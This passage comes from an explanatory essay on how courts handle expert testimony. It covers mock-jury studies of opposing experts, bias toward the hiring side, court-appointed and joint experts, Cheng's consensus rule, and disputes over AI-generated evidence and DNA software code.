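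The experiment did not include deliberation, and deliberation seems to have made questions about method more useful in Salerno's mock juries. Scobie also notes that every version included the defence psychologist, so nobody knows how much her testimony helped the defendant before the prosecution's expert undermined it.

In a 2009 follow-up, Levett and Kovera used a sexual harassment suit in which the plaintiff's expert presented a study that either had a control group or lacked one, which is the easiest kind of flaw to notice. This time, people who heard the opposing expert discuss the study's methods rated the sound study higher than the flawed one, which suggests some sensitisation. Their verdicts showed no such effect, because people were less likely to find for the plaintiff if there was any opposing expert, whether her own expert's research was sound or flawed.

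In her doctoral dissertation, *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (2005), Levett also looked for better ways to present an opposing expert. She tested several changes in a simulated murder trial and found them promising but unproven.

In 2015, Jones and Kovera had students judge a mock trial in which a defence expert described research on how stress affects eyewitnesses. Some students heard about a flawed version of the research, in which the people running the line-up knew which witnesses had been under high stress. When the prosecution's expert used a flow chart to explain what makes an experiment valid, 71 per cent of students correctly judged whether the stress research was sound. In the other groups that heard an opposing expert, 49 to 58 per cent did, which is close to guessing. The students' verdicts did not vary with the quality of the research,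 however. Those who saw the flow chart convicted less often, even though the prosecution's expert had presented it.

### Experts on eyewitness memory

Researchers have done many more experiments on experts who explain why eyewitnesses make mistakes. Most of these experts testify unopposed, and they cast doubt on an ordinary witness rather than another scientist. They can still be judged by a similar test. A useful expert should make jurors more doubtful of a witness who saw a masked man at night, but not of one who had a long look in daylight.

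*An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* (Wise, Sartori and colleagues, 2014) summarises a review by Michael Leippe and Donna Eisenstadt. In 10 of 12 studies from before 1995, the expert made mock jurors more sceptical of eyewitnesses. Leippe and Eisenstadt could assess sensitisation, meaning whether jurors got better at telling strong eyewitness evidence from weak, in eight of the studies and found it in only two. Seven later studies were also discouraging. In another study, by Martire and Kemp, people seemed to understand what the expert told them about confident witnesses but did not use it when judging a witness's accuracy.

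A second expert can undo the benefit of the first. In a study Brian Cutler and Steven Penrod reported in 1995, a defence expert helped mock jurors distinguish good viewing conditions from bad. When a prosecution expert described the limits of the research in reply, the jurors paid less attention to viewing conditions and became more sceptical of the identification. In a 2004 experiment by Devenport and Cutler, a prosecution expert lowered people's opinion of both the defence expert and psychology as a science. Jurors who react this way may also discount the next psychologist, however good her research is.

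### Rebutting forensic evidence

Scobie argues that sensitisation, which means helping jurors tell sound evidence from flawed evidence, is the wrong goal for much forensic evidence. Researchers can give mock jurors a sound and a flawed version of the same psychological study, but if nobody has shown that a method of comparing faces works, there is no sound version, and jurors should doubt all evidence based on that method. This argument is good for hair and bite mark comparison but weaker for fingerprint comparison, which the President's science advisers accepted as a valid method with a measurable error rate.

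Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, tested three kinds of rebuttal to fingerprint evidence on 1,716 adults who were eligible for jury service. CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a summary of the study, gives the share who voted to convict the defendant of robbery:

| Fingerprint testimony | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Prosecution expert declares a match | 76% |
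| Defence expert explains that the method is subjective and can go wrong | 58% |
| Defence expert finds the print too poor to compare | 38% |
| Defence expert finds that the print is not the defendant's | 32% |

The prosecution's expert raised the conviction rate by 52 points. The general warning about error then lowered it by 18 points, while the expert who excluded the defendant lowered it by 44. Jurors seem to have treated the two experts' opinions as roughly cancelling out. If they had simply believed the opposing expert, the rate should have fallen below the initial 24 per cent, because someone else's fingerprint at the scene may point to another culprit.

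That protects a defendant whom an examiner has wrongly matched to a print. But the prosecution's evidence was equally strong in every version, so the experiment cannot show whether a mistaken defence expert would cancel out a correct match just as easily.

A small 2026 master's thesis at Georgia Southern University also tested only invalid forensic testimony, which its 142 participants read in either simple or complex language. A defence rebuttal lowered their confidence in the defendant's guilt, in the evidence and in the prosecution's expert. Complexity had no significant effect on belief in guilt or on the expert's credibility. The thesis is further evidence that rebuttals reduce trust in bad evidence, but it does not show that they leave trust in good evidence intact.

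Scobie describes one study that included deliberation. In 2012, Goodman-Delahunty and Wakabayashi had mock juries watch experts disagree about traces of explosives, then analysed the jurors' discussions. The disagreement did not confuse the jurors, who debated both explanations and made fewer factual errors after deliberating. But no jury heard only one expert, so deliberation alone could have produced the improvement.

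### Experts drift towards the side that hires them

An opposing expert also has his own bias. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and two colleagues measured it in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on tests that predict whether sexual offenders will reoffend. In return, the experts agreed to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing many cases.

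A few weeks later, each expert met a real lawyer. The researchers had randomly assigned the experts to believe they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. According to the grant record on Grantome, the lawyer also hinted at future paid work. All 108 experts scored the same four files.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that on the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits scored out of 40, prosecution scores averaged about three points higher in the three main cases. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in nearly a third of the pairs. The effect was smaller on the Static-99R, a more structured test that, as Palo Alto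 University notes, leaves less to the expert's judgement.

Lawyers normally choose experts whose views suit them, but that cannot explain this gap because the experts were randomly assigned to a side. In a real case, such selection would probably widen the gap. The experts had also spent little time with the lawyer, whereas a real expert may work with one for months. Not every expert showed the bias, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* quotes Murrie as saying that most people in this work do try to be objective. Because every expert was assigned to a side, the study cannot show whether the prosecution's scores were too high, the defence's were too low, or both.

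Jurors will find this bias hard to detect. In the hired-gun experiments they distrusted experts who were highly paid and testified often, but an expert who does neither can still come to favour his client without knowing it. *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, from Palo Alto University, describes a later experiment with specialists in witness suggestibility. The results suggest that the bias may be worse when the evidence is weak, which is when jurors most need accurate criticism of it.

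### When a settled question looks evenly split

Even two unbiased experts can mislead a jury about what their field believes. Suppose that 95 per cent of specialists accept a finding. If a court picked two of them at random, they would disagree

2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5 per cent

of the time. In an evenly divided field, two randomly chosen specialists would disagree 50 per cent of the time. Disagreement between them would therefore be a reason to suspect a real controversy.

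Lawyers choose experts who support their case. If 95 percent of a field with a thousand members accepts a finding, fifty members still reject it, and a lawyer needs to hire only one of them. Jurors will then see one expert on each side, just as they would if the field were evenly split, so they can learn almost nothing from the disagreement about how many experts hold each view.

In Levett and Kovera's 2009 experiment, people who heard an opposing expert thought the first expert's research was less widely accepted. That belief lowered their estimate of the chance that the plaintiff had suffered harassment, whether or not the research was sound. An expert can tell the jury what most of her colleagues think, but the opposing expert can dispute that too, and jurors cannot survey the field to find out who is right.

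### Defendants who cannot pay for an expert

Most experts in criminal trials testify for the prosecution, as Scobie notes, and many defendants cannot afford one of their own. The Supreme Court recognised a limited right to expert help in *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985). Ake was tried for murdering a couple, and his only defence was insanity. No psychiatrist had assessed his state of mind at the time of the killings, and the trial judge refused to provide one. The jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to death. The justices ordered a new trial and held that if a poor defendant shows that his sanity is likely to be a significant issue, the state must give him access to a competent psychiatrist who will examine him and help prepare his defence. The defendant has no right to choose the psychiatrist. The ruling concerned psychiatrists, and courts have disagreed about how far it extends to other experts.

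Anthony Ray Hinton's case shows how little an inadequate expert can help. In 1985 Alabama charged him with murdering two restaurant managers. The case depended mainly on state examiners who testified that bullets from the crimes had come from his mother's revolver. Hinton's lawyer wrongly believed the law capped payment for an expert at $1,000, and at that price he could find only one person, whom he knew to be poorly qualified. On cross-examination, the prosecutor brought out that this witness had only one eye and had struggled to use the microscope. The jury convicted Hinton, and a judge sentenced him to death.

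Years after Anthony Ray Hinton's trial, three well-qualified examiners testified that they could not match the bullets to the revolver. In *Hinton v. Alabama* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Hinton's trial lawyer had performed inadequately because he had not learned that he could ask for more money to hire an expert. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2015, after Hinton had spent almost thirty years in prison.

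The ruling helps few other defendants, because the lawyer's error was not knowing the law on funding. The justices stressed that merely choosing a weak expert would not have been enough. A Justice Department draft on expert testimony (2014) quotes an earlier decision in which they accepted that in some cases "the only reasonable and available defense strategy requires consultation with experts". But in that decision they ruled against the prisoner, whose lawyer had not consulted a blood expert.

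### The argument for rivals

Hinton's case also supports the main argument for the adversarial system. The state's examiners had no reason to look for a mistake in their own work, but the defence did. A neutral expert may be fairer than a hired one, but gains little by spending another week on the raw data, whereas an opposing expert's client may go to prison if the expert misses something. Proposals to have AI systems debate each other also rely on giving each side a reason to find the other's mistakes.

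An opposing expert has a motive to exaggerate errors as well as find them. Exaggeration does less harm when others can check the criticism. If a rival points out that a study had no control group, jurors can confirm it from the study or from the first expert's answers, so it matters little that the rival is paid. If he scores an offender 24 on a psychopathy checklist and the other expert scores him 30, jurors have no way to check either number. Murrie's results suggest that allegiance to the hiring side is also stronger when scores depend more on judgement. Rivals are therefore more useful for exposing specific mistakes than for settling matters of degree.

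An opposing expert may also affect what the first expert is willing to claim. Scobie cites an argument by Koppl and Cowan (2010) that an unopposed forensic expert can behave like a wizard, while one who expects strong opposition has a reason to act more like a teacher. Mock-trial experiments cannot detect this benefit because the researchers script the first expert's testimony and keep it the same whether or not an opposing expert appears. If Koppl and Cowan are right, these experiments underestimate the value of opposing experts. But a forensic expert who knows that the defendant cannot afford an opposing expert has no such reason to be careful.

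## Neutral experts, joint testimony and deference to a field

A judge who doubts that two hired experts will enlighten a jury has other options. American judges can appoint their own expert. Judges in Australia and England can have the rival experts testify together, and English judges can make the parties share one expert. *The Consensus Rule* (Cheng, 2022) proposes a more radical change, in which jurors would decide what scientists believe instead of whether the science is right.

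### Court-appointed experts

Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may appoint an expert witness at a party's request or on her own initiative. She may ask the parties for names but can choose someone else, as long as that person agrees to serve. The expert reports his findings to both sides, and either side may depose him, call him at trial and cross-examine him. The judge sets his fee. In most civil cases the parties pay it in the shares she orders, and in criminal cases the public pays. She may tell the jury that the court appointed him, and the parties may still call their own experts.

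Some states are more cautious. Tennessee's *Rule 706* generally bars judges from appointing their own experts on questions a jury will decide.

Judges rarely use the federal rule. For *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), Cecil and Willging sent a questionnaire to all 537 active federal trial judges, and 431 replied. Only 86 had ever appointed an expert under the rule, and 45 of those had done so only once. They estimated the total at about 225 appointments. Cecil later told CancerNetwork that when the project began, he and his colleagues found far more articles calling for court-appointed experts than actual appointments.

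Of the judges who answered the question, 87 per cent thought that court-appointed experts could help in some cases, most often patent disputes. But patent cases made up only 96 of the 9,263 federal civil cases that ended during or after trial in the year to June 1990. When Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare, 50 described them as a step for extraordinary cases and 39 cited respect for the adversarial system. Some also realised too late that they needed help, or could not find a suitable expert or a way to pay one.

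Payment is hardest to arrange when one side is poor, which is often when a neutral expert would help most. Thirteen of the 45 judges who had made a single appointment did so because a party had offered no expert, usually for lack of money. In one case, a family blamed its injuries on a contaminated water supply, but its lawyer had hired no expert to show that the children had been harmed. The judge could have ended the case there, but he appointed an expert because children were involved.

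Another judge had to decide whether a planned school for children with multiple disabilities would stand on an earthquake fault. Distinguished experts on each side had become advocates. The judge could have ruled that the plaintiffs had failed to prove the danger, but the defendants had refused to allow tests that might have settled the question. After a trial without a jury, he reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The tests ruled out the danger, and the judge allowed construction to proceed. The neutral expert helped mainly by identifying evidence that nobody had collected, so the judge did not have to choose between the original experts on their word.

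Even the threat of appointing an expert can help. About a third of the judges who had appointed an expert only once had used the threat to encourage a settlement. Another judge, who had never appointed one, found that raising the possibility led lawyers to settle or to "tone down the position of their expert".

Neutrality is harder to guarantee than independence from the parties. The judges in the survey found experts mostly through personal and professional contacts, and the parties usually played no part in nominating them. An expert hired by neither party may still belong to one school of thought in a divided field, and a judge may not know enough to notice. Keith Findley, a law professor quoted in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Is an adversarial justice system compatible with good science?*, warns against assuming that a court's expert will reflect "true neutrality or truth in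 science".

The practice has not become common since the survey. In *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (2013), Sidak, who had served as Judge Richard Posner's appointed expert on damages, still called it a "rarely employed" solution.

### The breast implant panels

The best-known appointments came in the litigation over silicone breast implants. Thousands of women claimed in the 1990s that leaking silicone had given them diseases of the immune system and connective tissue, such as lupus. Manufacturers agreed to a settlement worth more than $4 billion in 1994, before scientists had completed much of the research on the claim. The settlement collapsed, and one manufacturer, Dow Corning, filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

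Two federal judges then recruited panels of scientists and used them differently. Laural Hooper, Cecil and Willging compared the panels in a report published by the Federal Judicial Center in 2001. In Oregon, Judge Robert Jones appointed technical advisers to help him decide whether the plaintiffs' experts met the reliability test. The advisers reported to him and did not testify to a jury. In December 1996 he excluded the testimony that implants caused systemic disease, but delayed the effect of his ruling until the other panel had reported.

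The other panel served Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama, who was managing the federal cases from across the country. He appointed an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist under Rule 706. They spent about two years on the evidence and reported in late 1998 that it did not show that implants caused systemic disease. Lawyers questioned them on video so that juries in many courts could see the same testimony. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, reached a similar conclusion in 1999.

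That agreement is good evidence that Pointer's panel read the research correctly. The panel also used experts efficiently, because thousands of cases depended on the same general question. Few single lawsuits could justify two years' work by four scientists. But the panel faced the same accusations as hired experts. Plaintiffs' lawyers tried to disqualify one member over his financial dealings with a company that had an interest in the litigation, but Pointer refused to remove him.

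In the Oregon case, the neutral advisers could explain the evidence to Jones, but he still had to decide whether an interpretation that some scientists considered legitimate was reliable enough for a jury to hear. Cheng quotes one of the advisers, an epidemiologist, who attributed the opposing positions to "different, but legitimate interpretations". The epidemiologist also noted that a scientist can wait for more data, while a doctor has to treat the patient now. Like the doctor, a court cannot wait for more data.

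### Whether jurors simply follow the court's expert

*Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts* (Brekke, Enko and colleagues, 1991) found little support for critics' fear that jurors will treat a court-appointed expert's opinion as the judge's own and defer to it blindly. The researchers showed a video of a re-enacted rape trial to 686 registered voters, of whom 540 deliberated and 146 served as alternates who did not. They varied whether the expert testimony came from the court or from the parties, whether it was one-sided or balanced, and whether it concerned lie detection or the psychological effects of rape.

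In *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert*, Cooper and Hall (2000) gave mock jurors a civil case about a car accident injury. Some heard only the parties' medical experts, while others also heard one appointed by the court. The court's expert did not automatically persuade them.

Federal judges, by contrast, told Cecil and Willging that an appointed expert's testimony or report strongly influenced the outcome. The two findings are compatible, because many of those cases had no jury, and a judge who appoints an expert has usually decided she needs one to resolve the question. A neutral expert who is right will also tend to agree with a correct verdict, whether or not the expert's testimony influenced it.

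Brekke's experiment cannot show whether jurors follow a court's expert for good reasons. Testing that would require comparing how jurors respond to sound and flawed versions of the same neutral testimony, as in the experiments on opposing experts. If jurors trust both versions equally, a judge who appoints a mistaken expert may do more harm than a party who hires one.

### Experts who testify together

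Australian courts and tribunals developed concurrent evidence, which lawyers call "hot-tubbing", to make disagreements between experts easier to compare. Each side still hires its own expert. The procedure usually runs as follows:

1. The experts exchange written reports.
2. They meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why.
3. The judge turns the disputed points into an agenda.
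4. At trial, the experts take the oath and sit together. The judge raises each point and asks for their views in turn.
5. The experts comment on each other's answers and may question each other. The lawyers then ask their own questions.

In an ordinary trial, days may pass between one expert's claim and the other's reply. When experts testify concurrently, the reply comes at once, and a false technical claim is harder to sustain in front of a colleague who can correct it. Goldman thought that a novice could learn from how well experts answer each other, and concurrent evidence makes those exchanges easier to follow.

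Evaluations of joint testimony are favourable but weak. Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal reviewed its own use of the procedure in 2005, and its members generally found that it made the evidence easier to compare and improved their decisions. England ran a pilot in Manchester from 2010. Hazel Genn's 2012 interim report was positive about quality and time saved, but drew on very few trials. England added the procedure to its civil practice rules in 2013. These reviews mostly recorded the opinions of judges, lawyers and experts who had used the procedure, and none could compare the resulting decisions with known correct answers.

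They also provide little evidence about juries, since judges or tribunal members decide nearly all of these cases. A judge can study the joint statement beforehand and stop an expert who dominates the discussion. Jurors might favour the expert who talks faster. The parties still hire the experts, so the allegiance that Murrie and his colleagues measured may persist after the experts meet.

### One expert for both sides

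England's civil procedure rules of 1999 went further by allowing a judge to order a single joint expert. The parties choose the expert together, or the court selects one or decides how the selection will be made. Each side may send the expert instructions, with a copy to the other side, and both are normally liable for the fee. They can also send the expert written questions about the report. Under a 2000 Court of Appeal ruling, a party with good reason to be dissatisfied may be able to obtain a second opinion.

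A government review in 2001 reported that joint experts seemed to be working well and had probably contributed to a less adversarial culture and earlier settlements. The reforms also changed much else in civil litigation, so these improvements may have had other causes.

Sharing an expert makes most sense when the question is routine and the stakes are modest, as in a dispute over the cost of repairing a roof. It avoids the false impression of an evenly split field, but it also removes the opposing expert, who has the strongest reason to look for mistakes. If a joint expert had wrongly matched the bullets in Anthony Ray Hinton's case, the error might have gone unnoticed because the defence would have had no examiner of its own.

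### Cheng's consensus rule

All these procedures still require a layperson to accept or reject an expert's scientific opinion. Cheng, who worked on the 2005 comparison of *Frye* and *Daubert*, thinks neither judges nor jurors can do this competently in the time a trial allows. He proposes a new rule of inference, Rule 702A, under which the jury would have to treat a fact involving specialised knowledge as established if the relevant scientific community believes it. Unlike the general acceptance test, the rule would have the jury decide what scientists accept, and would apply to facts rather than methods.

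Robert Joiner's claim shows how this would work. Under present law, a jury that heard his case would have to decide whether PCBs had contributed to his lung cancer. Under Cheng's rule, the case would proceed in these steps:

1. The judge separates out the general scientific question, which is whether PCBs can promote lung cancer in people. She checks that the experts know the field, but does not screen the mouse studies for reliability.
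2. Arnold Schecter, Joiner's expert, no longer explains why those studies convince him. He describes what the relevant scientists believe and supports this with reviews and statements by scientific bodies. The defendants' expert does the same.
3. The jurors decide whether the relevant community believes that PCBs can promote lung cancer. If it does, they must accept that as a fact. If it believes that PCBs cannot, they must accept that instead.
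4. If there is no consensus, the jurors decide the question themselves. Cheng would want them to choose among the positions that groups of experts hold, and to form their own view only if the field has not developed any.
5. The jurors then decide whether PCBs contributed to Joiner's own cancer. No scientific community has a view about one electrician. Cheng suggests that jurors either ask what it would probably conclude from his history, or find out which method it accepts and defer to an expert who applied it.

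The wording in the third step could decide the case. When Joiner sued, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified PCBs as probably carcinogenic to humans, with stronger evidence from animals than from people. In 2013 it removed the "probably", chiefly because of evidence about melanoma, a skin cancer. Today Joiner's lawyer could truthfully say that leading scientists believe PCBs cause cancer, and the defendants' lawyer could truthfully reply that the agency had not reached that conclusion about lung cancer. In *The Consensus Rule*, a reply with the same main title as Cheng's article, Evans (2022) argues that experts agree more readily on a modest claim than on a bold one, so the amount of consensus depends on the wording of the question.

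Jurors who considered lung cancer specifically would probably find no consensus. Joiner would not lose automatically, because Cheng does not want defendants to win just because scientists disagree. His rule would therefore have let a jury decide a claim that the trial judge ended. Those jurors would also have had to assess the science themselves, which Cheng says they cannot do. He answers that nobody can do much better than a coin flip when the experts are divided.

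Some law already resembles the rule. In the 1940s a California jury found that Charlie Chaplin was a child's father although blood tests had excluded him, because a man with type O blood cannot father a type B child whose mother is type A. After a public outcry, the drafters of model state laws proposed that courts accept such an exclusion when all the experts agreed, and otherwise leave the question open. In malpractice cases, too, jurors have traditionally decided whether a doctor followed the profession's customary practice, not whether that practice was wise.

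### Whether jurors could find the consensus

Schachtman, a defence lawyer, expects endless argument over whose opinion counts. In *Cheng’s Proposed Consensus Rule for Expert Witnesses*, he asks whether cardiologists or epidemiologists should judge a claim that a drug causes heart attacks. Evans, a sociologist who supports deference to scientists in principle, adds that two communities may each have a consensus that contradicts the other's. His example is the dispute between fingerprint examiners and their academic critics over both what the consensus is and whose views are relevant.

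In *Manufacturing Consensus*, Schachtman asks what would happen if a field split 51 to 49, or if many of its members had never studied the question. Cheng defines a consensus as a position that reasonable experts, including those who disagree with it, would agree represents their community. This requires more than a majority but less than unanimity, so a field split 51 to 49 has no consensus. The definition is less helpful when a few active researchers agree but most members have no informed view.

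Cheng accepts that experts would still contradict each other about what their field believes, but he thinks a layperson can resolve such disputes without scientific training. Evans replies that jurors would fall back on everyday judgements about whom to trust, which Cheng himself considers a poor guide to scientific claims. Cheng is right when a scientific body has issued a clear statement, because a juror can read it and see which witness described it accurately. If there is no such statement, Evans's objection holds, because the juror has only the two witnesses' accounts of what their colleagues think, and their credentials and manner may sway her as before.

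In *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024) propose that the judge decide whether a field has reached a consensus. Scientists or sociologists who know the field would describe its views at a pretrial hearing. If the judge found a consensus, she would instruct the jury to follow it; otherwise, the present reliability test would apply. They argue that judges would improve with practice, whereas most jurors would face the task only once. This arrangement seems better for general questions that recur in many cases, though judges' poor record with forensic evidence gives little reason to expect them to improve quickly.

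### Fields that are wrong together

Even an accurate report of a consensus can mislead a jury if the field is mistaken. Most doctors once blamed stomach ulcers on acid and dismissed the two researchers who blamed a bacterium. The researchers won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Cheng replies that such cases are famous because they are rare. A court that tried to identify the dissenters who are right would mostly choose people who were wrong, so following the consensus should produce fewer errors overall.

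Forensic science is a harder case because a field's members may share a financial interest in their method. Cheng concedes that his rule would have done little to stop the use of fingerprint, handwriting or bite-mark evidence. He argues that the existing tests did little better, and that change should come from experts, including those who enter from other fields. He also rejects an exception for fields that look obviously unsound. In research on predicting dangerousness, a simple statistical rule often outperformed clinicians, and letting clinicians override it in special cases made the predictions worse.

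That analogy supports a firm rule only if the rule is accurate. Researchers can check a statistical prediction against what people later did, but for decades nobody checked hair examiners this way. A court could avoid the problem by defining the relevant community broadly, as California's Supreme Court did with voiceprints. But someone must then decide which outsiders belong, and that decision could settle the case.

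Philosophers and lawyers have also objected that a verdict should rest on reasons the jury understands. Cheng answers that most human knowledge depends on other people's testimony, and that his rule leaves questions of value to the jury. Scientists could establish that a chemical causes cancer, for example, but jurors would decide whether a manufacturer had been careless. Caudill and colleagues join him in calling for experiments on how judges and expert witnesses would perform under such a rule.

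### Instructions, notes and questions

Smaller reforms are meant to make the jury's task easier without changing it. The standard instructions offer little practical help. Cheng quotes Oklahoma's, which tells jurors that they need not "surrender" their own judgement to a witness because of the person's education, training or experience, but does not explain how to judge whether a study is sound.

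More specific instructions can make jurors sceptical of strong and weak evidence alike. In 2011 New Jersey's Supreme Court called for detailed warnings about the causes of eyewitness error. Athan Papailiou and two colleagues tested the resulting instructions in 2015 and found that mock jurors became less willing to convict whether the identification was strong or weak. Eastwood and Caldwell had found no effect on verdicts when a judge explained the weaknesses of hair comparison.

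Written aids seem to work somewhat better. Michael Dann, Valerie Hans and David Kaye showed 480 people from a Delaware jury pool a mock robbery trial with mitochondrial DNA evidence, then had them deliberate in juries of eight. Some received a checklist for working through the DNA evidence, or a notebook with the expert's slides and a glossary. These aids modestly improved understanding. The flow chart in Jones and Kovera's experiment also helped students judge whether research was valid, but it did not make their verdicts reflect the quality of the research.

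Tutorials have less direct evidence to support them. Many federal judges show jurors in patent trials a Federal Judicial Center video of about seventeen minutes, but it explains how patents work, not the disputed technology. Someone both sides trusted would have to write a tutorial on the technology itself, and any mistake in it would reach every juror with the court's apparent approval.

Letting jurors take notes costs courts almost nothing. In a 1994 experiment with a complex injury case, Lynne ForsterLee and colleagues found that mock jurors who took notes distinguished better between more and less badly injured plaintiffs. Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod studied notes and questions in real courtrooms, including 160 trials in 33 states. Jurors who could ask witnesses questions felt better informed, and neither practice caused the disruption that opponents had predicted or clearly changed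 verdicts. Unlike lectures or notes, jurors' questions show lawyers what the jury has misunderstood while there is still time to explain it.

### What each procedure asks a layperson to judge

The table assumes that a jury decides the facts, although judges usually do so where concurrent evidence and joint experts are common.

| Procedure | What the jurors must judge | What they must take on trust |
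|---|---|---|
| Opposing experts | Which scientific argument is stronger | That the two experts fairly represent the field |
| Court-appointed expert | Whether to accept his opinion over those of hired experts | That the judge chose well |
| Concurrent evidence | Who answers the other's points better | That the experts have identified their real disagreements |
| Single joint expert | Whether there is reason to doubt the only opinion | That the expert would have noticed his own mistakes |
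| Cheng's consensus rule | Who describes the field's beliefs accurately | That the field is right |
| Consensus hearing before a judge | Nothing on that point, if the judge finds a consensus | That both the judge and the field are right |

The consensus rule is easiest to apply when many scientists have independently studied a general claim and published their conclusions, as they eventually did with breast implants. It helps much less when the dispute concerns one object or one person. No scientific community has examined the bullets in a particular murder or the length of a particular skid mark, and a jury that learns the method is sound still doesn't know whether this expert used it properly. Checking that requires someone with the necessary skill, such as an opposing expert, to repeat the work.

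## Evidence produced by artificial intelligence

A second engineer can check a skid-mark calculation by hand. To check an opinion that software produced, she may need the program, its training data and the exact inputs, and the testifying witness may have none of these.

Suppose a detective runs a still from a shop's camera through a facial recognition program and tells the jury the name it returned. His oath covers only what he did and saw, and the program cannot be put under oath or penalised for a wrong answer. If the defence lawyer asks how often the program confuses two people in poor light, the detective can truthfully reply that he only ran the search. Questioning him will not reveal whether the developers trained the program on too few faces like the defendant's.

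One advantage of software over a human expert is that researchers can run the same program on thousands of cases with known answers. A court's assessment of the software therefore depends heavily on whether someone independent of the developer has run such tests on cases like the one in court.

The legal rules depend on who presents the AI output. When an expert relies on AI, Rule 702 covers the whole opinion, including the software's part in it. When a party offers the output alone, or through a lay witness such as a detective, the rule does not clearly apply, although the jury hears the same conclusion. Fabricated recordings raise the separate question of whether the item is authentic. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced such a challenge, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

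### Experts who could not explain their software

In *State v. Puloka* (2024), Washington State prosecutors had charged Joshua Puloka with shooting three people dead outside a bar near Seattle. He claimed self-defence. A bystander had filmed part of the incident on a phone, and the defence wanted to show the jury a version that a video editor had sharpened with a commercial AI program.

A forensic video analyst testified for the prosecution that the enhanced video had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original. The program had generated the extra pixels by estimating what belonged there. The defence's editor did not know what videos the developers had used to train the program. Washington uses the general acceptance test, and the judge excluded the enhanced video because forensic video analysts had not accepted the technique. Professional filmmakers do use such programs, so it mattered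 which field's acceptance the judge required, as it had with voiceprints in California.

The ruling seems right because an enhanced frame combines what the camera recorded with estimates of what it missed, and jurors cannot tell which is which. Both sides still had access to the original footage.

In *Matter of Weber*, a New York case over whether a trustee should have sold a property in the Bahamas, the damages expert had used Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, to check his calculations. He could not remember what he had asked it, name the sources it had used or explain how it worked.

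The judge tried Copilot himself, asking it on three court computers what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. He got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and $951,000. The judge acknowledged that the answers differ by only about 0.3 per cent, but a calculation with fixed inputs should have one answer. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that a hearing on general acceptance should come first.

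A newer system that writes and runs code would probably return the same figure every time, so the experiment is dated. The expert's missing records are a more lasting problem, because without the prompt nobody could tell whether Copilot had checked his calculation or a different one.

### Citations that do not exist

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a political satirist and a state legislator challenged Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes. The state's attorney general defended the law with a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies technology and deception. The challengers' lawyers could not find one of the articles he cited.

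Hancock explained that he had used GPT-4o while drafting. It had invented two of his citations and given the wrong authors for a third. He stood by his conclusions and offered a corrected declaration. In January 2025 the judge accepted that he had made an honest mistake, but she excluded the original declaration despite his credentials and refused the corrected one. She said that he had signed the original under penalty of perjury and that its false citations had destroyed his credibility with the court. The error was especially embarrassing given the subject of the case. Invented citations in another expert's report led to the *Thesis Nootropics* ruling in August 2026.

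Invented citations are among the easiest AI errors to catch, because a lawyer with no scientific training can search for an article. If a chatbot misdescribes a real study, the citation passes that check, and only someone who reads and understands the study can notice the error. Courts therefore can't infer much from their experience with false citations about how many subtler errors get through.

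### Access to the code of DNA software

The longest-running disputes concern programs that interpret mixed DNA. A swab from a gun may carry traces of several people, with parts of each profile missing. Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix model the many ways in which the mixture could have arisen and report a likelihood ratio:

P(these DNA results, if the defendant contributed) ÷ P(these DNA results, if an unknown person contributed instead).

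A likelihood ratio of 1,000 means that the DNA results are a thousand times more probable if the defendant contributed to the sample than if he did not. The odds that he contributed also depend on the other evidence, so they are not necessarily a thousand to one. An analyst cannot calculate the ratio by hand, and it varies with the program's assumptions, such as how often a fragment of someone's DNA goes undetected.

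Two DNA analysis programs can give different results for the same sample. In the New York murder case against Oral Hillary, who was acquitted in 2016, TrueAllele gave an inconclusive result for a sample from under the victim's fingernails, while STRmix linked the sample to Hillary. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local police laboratory had not validated the program on its own equipment and samples.

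Defendants have asked for the source code, the instructions that programmers wrote, to look for mistakes. Developers reply that the code is a trade secret and that validation studies already show that the program works. In 2015, a California appeals court sided with TrueAllele's developer because the defendant, Martell Chubbs, had not shown that he needed the code to test the program's reliability. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), the same company argued that its roughly 170,000 lines of code would take a person eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. A New Jersey appeals court ordered it to let the defence's experts examine the code under a protective order.

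In 2022 New York's highest court upheld John Wakefield's conviction, which was based on TrueAllele, even though the defence had never seen the software's code. The court found the method generally accepted and rejected Wakefield's argument that he had a constitutional right to confront the software. His lawyer had cross-examined TrueAllele's creator, which few defendants will be able to do.

The best argument for giving the defence access to a program's code comes from a program written by New York City's forensic laboratory. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the laboratory to give the code to the defence in a gun case. The defence's expert reported that the program sometimes dropped data from its calculations, which its users might not have known. The laboratory maintained that this did not make the results unreliable. Caproni now sits on the committee that drafts the federal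 evidence rules.

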